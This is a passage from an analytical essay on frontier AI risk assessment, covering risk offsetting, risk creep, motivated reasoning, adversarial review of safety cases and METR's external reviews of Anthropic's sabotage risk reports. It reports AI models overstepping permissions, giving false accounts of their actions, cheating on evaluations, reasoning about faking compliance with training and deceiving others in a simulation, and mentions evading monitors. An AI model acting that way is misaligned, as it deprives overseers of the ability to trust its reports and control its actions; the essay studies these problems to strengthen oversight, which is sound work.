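Some ways of offsetting a bad result are uncontroversial. If a model oversteps its permissions, the developer can stop it from making irreversible changes, which reduces the harm from each overstep. Caputo and colleagues describe a risk budget in which companies choose the cheapest safeguards that bring the risk down to an acceptable level. They note that a regulator might still require some safeguards whatever the cost, such as protection against model theft. A good result on an unrelated test, however, does not reduce the harm from the problem the bad result revealed.

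A French railway safety principle allows unrelated risks to offset each other. Under *globalement au moins équivalent* ("globally at least equivalent"), a new system must be at least as safe overall as a comparable existing one, so some risks may rise if others fall by enough.

Suppose the developer of the invented model applies this test after adding its new safeguards. The figures for the older model are invented.

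| Yearly chance of a serious incident | Older model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to customers' systems | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| Poisoning | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Harm from an encouraged delusion | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Total | 1.2% | 0.9% |

The new model passes because its total risk is lower. The principle lets engineers redesign a system without improving every part of it, and it doesn't require anyone to decide how much risk is acceptable in absolute terms. A developer that insisted on improvement everywhere might keep a more dangerous model in use because its replacement was slightly worse in one respect.

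But a poisoning is now two and a half times as likely as before. A railway passenger who faces a higher risk of one kind of accident usually benefits from the lower risk of another, but a poisoning victim may never have used the AI model and gains nothing from safer customer databases. The total also counts all serious incidents equally, so the new model might do more harm even though fewer incidents are expected.

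The principle is therefore most convincing when the same people bear both risks and the harms can be measured in the same unit. A developer could allow offsets between A and D, which both affect customers' systems, but require a separate justification for any increase in B.

### Can benefits justify a higher risk?

Standards differ on whether benefits belong in a risk assessment. Ziosi and colleagues explain that ISO 31000, a general risk management standard, covers opportunities as well as negative consequences. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which deals with safety, defines risk only by the probability and severity of harm. For frontier AI, Ziosi and colleagues give priority to Guide 51's definition because the main aim is to protect people.

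The argument for including benefits is that people lose them when a useful model is held back. An assessment based only on harm would always favour not releasing a model. Caputo and colleagues suggest that benefits might sometimes outweigh the need for certain safeguards, or even justify releasing a high-risk system.

However, benefits are even harder to measure than risks. A model might contribute to a cure for cancer, but nobody can predict how much any one model will help. Caputo and colleagues also see no clear way to compare economic growth with expected deaths from a terrorist attack. They conclude that risk assessments should focus on harm until such comparisons improve.

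That is sound advice for the final review, when a company with a finished product has a strong incentive to overestimate its benefits. But the developer should consider benefits earlier, when it decides how much risk to tolerate and before it sees the test results, because a 1% yearly chance of a serious incident is tolerable only if people get something worthwhile in return.

It should also count only the benefits that would be lost by delaying. If the developer spends another month testing the invented model, its customers lose only one month of whatever advantage that model has over the one they already use.

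Weighing benefits against risks is easier to justify for medical devices, because the patient who takes the risk usually gets the benefit too. The same could be true of an AI system that helps doctors diagnose a rare disease. It is much less true of a general-purpose model that helps programmers work faster but slightly increases other people's risk of being poisoned.

### Ten small steps from one model to the next

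Comparison with an earlier model is a special case of offsetting, and it allows risk creep. Suppose a developer accepts each new model if it is no more than 10% riskier than the last. After ten releases, the risk is:

1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6 times the starting level

Medical researchers call a similar problem "biocreep", in which each new drug is slightly less effective than the one it was tested against, until the latest may be hardly better than no treatment.

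Fixed limits would eventually stop the drift, some much sooner than others. In the next table, the invented model's failure rates and its total risk, initially 0.9%, all rise by 10% with each release while use stays the same.

| Measure | Starting level, as a share of its limit | First later release above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Total yearly risk | 90% | 2nd |
| B | 80% | 3rd |
| D | 60% | 6th |
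| A | 50% | 8th |
| C | 40% | 10th |

In this example, the limit on total risk would stop the drift first. With only the separate limits, the second release would pass even though its total risk would be above the 1% tolerance.

A stricter rule that allows no increase at all might not prevent drift, because testers may not notice a small increase. Finding A occurs in 1 of 20,000 tasks. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% rise in that rate at the usual 5% significance level, testers would need to run about 33 million tasks on each model. With a realistic number of tests, they would often find no significant difference and approve a slightly worse model.

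The developer should therefore compare each model with a fixed baseline as well as with its predecessor. Rises of 10% in each of ten releases compound to about 160%, which is much easier to detect than each separate rise. To make that comparison, the developer has to keep the baseline model and the tests, and rerun that model whenever the tests change.

### The risk from every developer together

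Even a developer that prevents drift controls only its own share of the risk. Caputo and colleagues point out that discussions of risk management often focus on individual companies, although society accepts the combined risk from all of them.

Suppose eight developers each have four models in use, and every model has the invented model's 0.9% yearly chance of a serious incident. All 32 models are within a 1% tolerance. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one serious incident in a year is:

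1 − (1 − 0.009)³² ≈ 25%

If each of the eight developers uses a competitor's model as its baseline, they can all claim to add no risk while the total risk grows. Caputo and colleagues also warn that systems from different companies may interact and cause unforeseen harm, which no company would find by testing its own model alone.

Adding up the companies' figures can overstate the risk too. If a new model only takes users away from an equally risky one, the number of tasks in which something can go wrong hardly changes. To estimate the total, a government would need to know how much people use each model, and the companies would need to define a serious incident in the same way. Caputo and colleagues favour more standardised risk management partly for this reason.

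## Who should make the combined judgement, and how can it be checked?

With its new safeguards, the invented model has an estimated 0.9% yearly chance of causing a serious incident, just within the developer's 1% tolerance. People chose that tolerance and decided what counts as a serious incident. They also had to estimate the remaining risk from Findings A (oversteps) and D (false accounts), because nobody has yet observed the safeguards for a full year. They estimated 0.3%. An estimate of 0.5% would have raised the total to 1.1%, and the same rule would have blocked the release.

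A formula can't remove this kind of judgement, so it matters who makes the estimates and whether anyone else can check them.

### How the hoped-for answer gets into the estimates

Psychologists distinguish reasoning to find the right answer from reasoning to reach a particular one, which they call motivated reasoning. Barrett and colleagues worry that developers will engage in motivated reasoning when they argue for the safety of their own models. Even without lying, a team that already believes its model is bad at hacking might choose test tasks that are unlikely to reveal the ability. If this bias made every estimate for the invented model a fifth too low, the true total would be about 1.1%.

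A survey at Anthropic shows how easily a process can favour one conclusion. Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of the company's tests of autonomous work, so Anthropic relied mainly on asking 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Five initially gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted those five, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

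METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that Anthropic followed up only with survey respondents whose answers implied more risk. Employees could also see from the survey's title which safety level it was about, and the lowest probability they could choose was "<50%". In a summary of its original review, METR (2026) adds that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no.

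METR had no reason to think that Anthropic put strong pressure on the five employees, though it saw only summaries of the follow-ups. But selective checking can bias a result even if everyone answers honestly. Some employees may have overstated or understated the risk because they misread the question, and Anthropic's follow-ups could correct only the overstatements.

### Why safety engineers distrust a single number

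Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, interviewed 19 people who had worked on safety cases or similar arguments for real systems, in industries such as cars, defence and rail. Thirteen had a negative opinion of quantitative methods for calculating confidence, although a fixed method might seem to leave less room for wishful thinking. One had a positive opinion, two didn't know the methods, and three gave answers that the researchers couldn't classify.

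The critics doubted that the methods produce trustworthy results. Some thought a number with no basis in reality was worse than none, because managers who trust numbers elsewhere in engineering might trust this one too. Others said that a safety case contains too much detail to reduce to a few figures, or that experts can't reliably turn what they know into the numbers the methods need. One imagined telling a regulator that the team was 86% confident in a system and then having to prove the figure.

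Participants also raised the practical objections that it is unclear whether a confidence of 0.82 is enough to deploy a system, or what to do if two experts enter different numbers. Assigning the numbers can also take a lot of work. Diemert and colleagues mention a safety case with about 500 parts, and some methods require several numbers for each part.

However, only two of the 19 participants had used quantitative methods on a real system. One was the person who favoured them, and the other's opinion was unclear. The 13 critics were therefore mostly judging methods they had read about or tried on small examples. The researchers also recruited participants through their own professional networks. The interviews are good evidence that these methods are rarely used and little trusted, but weak evidence that they fail when people try them.

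The one supporter had found that experts give more useful estimates when they start from a provisional figure and correct it. This approach could help an AI developer too, though a low starting figure might pull everyone's estimates down.

All 19 participants relied on some form of review, and 12 had deliberately looked for doubts that could defeat an argument. One organisation had written a safety case for every release of its product. When it first looked for such doubts, it found about 25 problems it had never noticed, around 12 of which were hard to fix. This is only one person's recollection, but it suggests that a team can argue for a system's safety several times without noticing flaws in the argument.

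### Three rounds of challenge

Barrett and colleagues propose that developers accept some bias in the team that writes the safety case and appoint other people to argue against it. They compare this to a trial, in which the defence lawyer isn't expected to be impartial because a prosecutor argues the other side.

The company first puts together a team with varied expertise. The challenge then takes place in three rounds:

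1. **The team challenges itself.** Members hold regular sessions to look for weaknesses. They might imagine that the safety case has failed and ask what the most likely reason was.
2. **Other employees challenge the team.** These are experts who had no direct part in building the case.
3. **Outsiders challenge the company.** They might come from a testing organisation, a government agency or a university.

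The team revises its argument after each round, and any doubts it can't readily resolve become residual doubts. Anthropic has used the last two rounds. Bowman, Wagner et al. (2025) published their assessment, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, with one review by colleagues and another by METR.

For the invented model, the team might notice that Finding E (remarks about being under test) casts doubt on the rates for A and D. A colleague from another team might ask how often the model misreports its own oversteps. An outsider might then ask to read the 200 reports the model gave after overstepping, instead of accepting that 30% were false.

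Some practical evidence supports the last round. Barrett and colleagues cite the case of a missile defence system whose outside reviewers discovered that it could launch a missile by accident. Someone involved in the review gave part of the credit to the reviewers' different mindset, since they had no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe.

Opposite biases don't necessarily cancel out. Internal challengers work for the same company and may also want the release to succeed. Several people in the interview study said there is no clear rule for when to stop looking for doubts, so a developer could end the search when the answer suits it. Deciding in advance how long the search will last and how many challengers will take part would make that harder.

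In British safety engineering, the person who decides whether to accept the remaining risk is often called the "risk owner". Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) explain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that the risk owner can spend more to reduce the risk or accept it, for instance because the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. They also warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that approves what the company was going to do anyway.

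An AI developer should name one person to decide whether each model's overall risk is acceptable. That person needs the authority to delay the release and shouldn't be responsible for meeting the release date. A committee can advise, but if the whole committee is responsible for the decision, each member can assume that someone else checked how the findings fit together.

### Asking a language model how likely each doubt is

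Barrett and colleagues also tried to make estimates of uncertainty less dependent on the team. They used 50 instances of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as simulated experts. Each instance estimated a probability, received a summary of the other answers and estimated again. The process stopped when the answers were close enough together, or after five rounds.

They first tried the method on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The questions appeared after the model's training data ended, and the outcomes were known by the time of the experiment. The simulated panel was better calibrated than the site's users, meaning its probabilities more closely matched how often the events happened.

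The panel then estimated the chance that each of eight doubts about a published template for a cybersecurity safety case was justified.

| Doubt | Estimated probability |
|---|---|
| Attackers' own data undermine the evaluation | 73% |
| Cyber risks develop faster than monitoring | 71% |
| Serious attacks stay undisclosed | 69% |
| Combined scores miss real capabilities | 68% |
| Developers have reasons not to shut a system down | 67% |
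| Evaluators under pressure choose biased tasks | 66% |
| Developers can't see how others enhance the model | 62% |
| Models scheme and get round fine-tuning | 19% |

The method is fairly repeatable. When the researchers ran it ten times, each estimate typically varied by four to seven percentage points.

These estimates could still be wrong even if they are repeatable and the panel is well calibrated on the forecasting questions. If 30% of a set of events happen, a forecaster who says "30%" every time is perfectly calibrated, even if they know nothing about any particular event. Seven of the eight estimates fall between 62% and 73%, so the panel hardly distinguished between those doubts. It also gave a much lower probability to the doubt about models scheming, a subject on which a model's answer may be unreliable. Unlike most forecasting questions, a doubt about a safety argument may never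 get a clear answer.

The numbers also apply to an unfinished argument. If they are taken literally and treated as independent, the chance that none of the eight doubts is justified is only about 0.03%. Barrett and colleagues expect developers to reduce or remove most of the doubts with more work, but seven of the estimates are too close together to help much in deciding which doubt to address first.

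In the experiment, when the simulated experts disagreed more on a forecasting question, their combined answer was more often wrong, though the evidence for this was borderline. Developers could use disagreement as a sign that people should look at a doubt more closely. Barrett and colleagues suggest combining models with human experts, which seems sensible. GPT-4o-mini is now an old, small model, so a newer one might do better, but developers would still have to test it on doubts whose answers they already know.

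### What METR saw when it reviewed Anthropic's reports

METR's published reviews show what an outsider with good access can contribute. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers Opus 4.6. Both examine whether a model's misaligned actions could contribute to a catastrophe. The later review of automated research is narrower.

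| Review | What METR saw beyond the public report | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage, October 2025 | The full report, an internal review, sample data from alignment tests, answers to a checklist and an interview with one employee | Anthropic corrected a claim about its training. Significant issues fell from 6 to 3, and minor ones from 17 to 9 |
| Sabotage, March 2026 | The full report, a draft internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions | METR removed 2 significant and 6 minor issues after Anthropic revised the report |
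| Automated research, May 2026 | The survey questions, summaries of the follow-ups and some results of internal monitoring | METR expected Anthropic to correct the miscounted answer |

METR therefore saw minor findings as well as conclusions, though usually only a selection or summary of the findings. In 2025, Anthropic initially told METR that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because it could teach a model to hide its intentions from anyone who reads that reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further and found that the pressure may not have been negligible. Anthropic found the problem itself, but it might not have checked if METR hadn't asked.

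The March 2026 review comes close to the combined judgement that this kind of evidence needs. METR listed several instances of misbehaviour by Opus 4.6, none very serious:

- It cheated in 19 runs of METR's tasks, compared with 5 for its predecessor, although METR had not tested the two models in quite the same way.
- In 2 of 250 observations, it openly reasoned about pretending to comply with its training.
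- It was sometimes overeager when using software, and it deceived others in a simulated business.

METR described the cases that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed as low in severity, but together they gave METR the impression that similar behaviours might remain undetected. It reasoned the same way about a mistake in one of Anthropic's experiments. The model was probably worse at hidden sabotage than the flawed experiment suggested, which was reassuring, but the mistake also made METR slightly more suspicious of Anthropic's other experiments.

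METR still had to combine its own criticisms. It calls an issue "minor" if it is very unlikely to change the report's main conclusion, "significant" if it adds meaningful uncertainty without changing that conclusion, and "critical" if it probably would change it. In March 2026 METR found several significant issues and was uncertain whether Opus 4.6 could hide misaligned goals, but it still agreed that the overall risk was very low. It explains why, but gives no rule for how many significant issues would amount to a critical one. So outside reviewers, though they have less stake in the release, also have to combine findings by judgement.

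METR was confident partly because Opus 4.6 had been in public use for weeks without a major incident. In the May review, METR also said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had relied only on the evidence in the original report. Anthropic couldn't have had evidence from public use when it decided to release the model. METR's agreement therefore supports the conclusion about risk more strongly than it supports the decision to release.

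Outside review isn't automatic either. Opus 5.5's misalignment rating was based on Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report. According to thezvi, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose its directors, could have asked for an outside review of that report but had not done so.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of the AI agents that four participating companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, use internally. METR states that the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. This statement is useful because readers can't judge the importance of redacted passages themselves.

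### Evaluators inside the company, and auditors

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. According to a progress report by METR (2026), one of its researchers had already spent weeks inside Anthropic, with access to internal systems, testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents. That arrangement covered only one safeguard, so it doesn't show that an embedded evaluator will see every minor finding about a new model.

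The promises will be easier to assess once evaluators publish what they were allowed to read and whether they saw it before or after release. An evaluator who attends the final review but receives only a summary would learn little about what the team left out, while one with access to the original test records could check, for example, whether a failure was relabelled an "observation" before the committee saw it.

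Illinois's SB 315 legally requires audits, while the voluntary White House accord of September 2026 calls for an external auditor. An audit requirement doesn't by itself determine what the auditor will examine. If auditors check only whether a company followed its own framework, they may confirm that the right person approved the release but not read the findings themselves. Most company frameworks also lack a rule for combining minor findings, so a company could ignore their combined risk and still pass.

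Both should be judged by whether the auditor can choose which findings to inspect. Financial auditors select their own samples because a company that chose them could leave out unfavourable ones. An AI auditor should be able to do the same, and should see the list of tests the developer ran as well as the failures. The September promises and the accord were commitments to future checks, so they deserve less weight than METR's completed reviews until they produce published work that can be examined.

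### What independence costs

Reviewers need the company's help to see confidential evidence, which gives the company some power over them. METR signed a nondisclosure agreement with Anthropic, and Anthropic could veto publication of both 2026 reviews. It didn't use the veto, and METR says it wants to limit such rights to redactions in future. Anthropic also let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people might have noticed if the review had never appeared. Even so, a reviewer who hopes to be invited back has a reason to soften its criticism.

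A reviewer with no ties to the company would avoid that problem but might miss important evidence. The correction about training pressure came from a confidential exchange, and an outsider with only the public report would probably not have known what to ask. Embedded evaluators should get even better access, but they will work every day alongside the people whose judgement they are supposed to challenge.

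Outside reviewers are also limited by their expertise. METR said that it lacked the expertise to investigate some claims about biology and cybersecurity in depth, and it didn't review the Risk Report's sections on chemical and biological weapons. So none of its three reviews covered all of a model's risks together. Separate specialists could review each field, but someone would still have to compare their conclusions. Otherwise the outside reviewers would leave the same gaps between fields as the company's own teams.

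Reviews also take weeks. METR's review in 2025 took about ten weeks, and its two reviews in 2026 took three weeks and then seven, counting from when Anthropic shared its material to the last draft. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 three weeks after Fable 5.1. If every review had to start when a model was finished, even the quickest would take as long as the gap between those releases.

A company can reduce the delay by starting the review earlier. Feakins and colleagues criticise AI safety cases for concentrating on the moment of deployment. They argue that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, not merely because they don't crash in tests. An outside reviewer who reads findings as they arrive could finish soon after the last test, and would also see which results the team changed its mind about.

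It is probably best to use both an embedded evaluator, who has the access to follow the tests and ask for more, and a separate outsider, who is more independent and checks the record after the risk owner has decided. For a small update to a widely used model, a few days' work by the embedded evaluator might be enough. A model with new dangerous abilities justifies waiting for both, unless the delay would leave people using something worse.

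### What another reviewer would need

The procedure for re-examining minor findings already calls for a record of the results, limits, exposure and reasons. To repeat the judgement, a reviewer also needs to know how the estimates changed before everyone agreed on them.

Suppose three assessors separately estimate the remaining risk from A and D at 0.2%, 0.3% and 0.6%. After discussion they agree on 0.3%, which gives the total of 0.9%. With the third assessor's estimate, the total would have been 1.2%, too high for release. If the record contains only the agreed figure, readers can't see that the assessors disagreed by enough to change the release decision.

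| What the developer records | Example from the invented model | What a reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|
| First estimates, made separately | 0.2%, 0.3% and 0.6% for A and D | Whether discussion moved the group towards release, and why |
| Original test material | The 20 oversteps and the 200 reports that followed | Whether "false account" means the same thing to another reader |
| Every doubt, who raised it and who closed it | "The monitor has not been tried on irreversible actions" | Whether the person who closed it had evidence or was in a hurry |
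| What would have changed the verdict | A total above 1%, written down before testing | Whether the developer moved the limit afterwards |
| The risk owner's name and reasons | Accepts 0.9%, with agents barred from irreversible changes | Who has to answer if the reasons were poor |

The doubts should include vague ones, such as the unease testers felt before OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, because a later reviewer may recognise a problem that the first one couldn't name. It is also easy to neglect to state in advance what would change the verdict. METR complained that Anthropic never gave even a rough idea of how much misaligned behaviour, or what kind, would be compatible with a model having dangerous goals.

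The developer can test the record of the judgement by removing the verdict and giving the rest to a second group. That group may reasonably reach a different answer, for example because it tolerates less risk, but its members should be able to point to the entry where they disagree. If they can't tell why the first group accepted the model, the record doesn't have enough detail, even if both groups would have released the model.

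Some of this material would be dangerous to publish, including the chemistry answers behind Finding B and any reliable way to evade the monitor. The developer can keep those parts confidential and let an outside reviewer state publicly whether they affect the conclusion.
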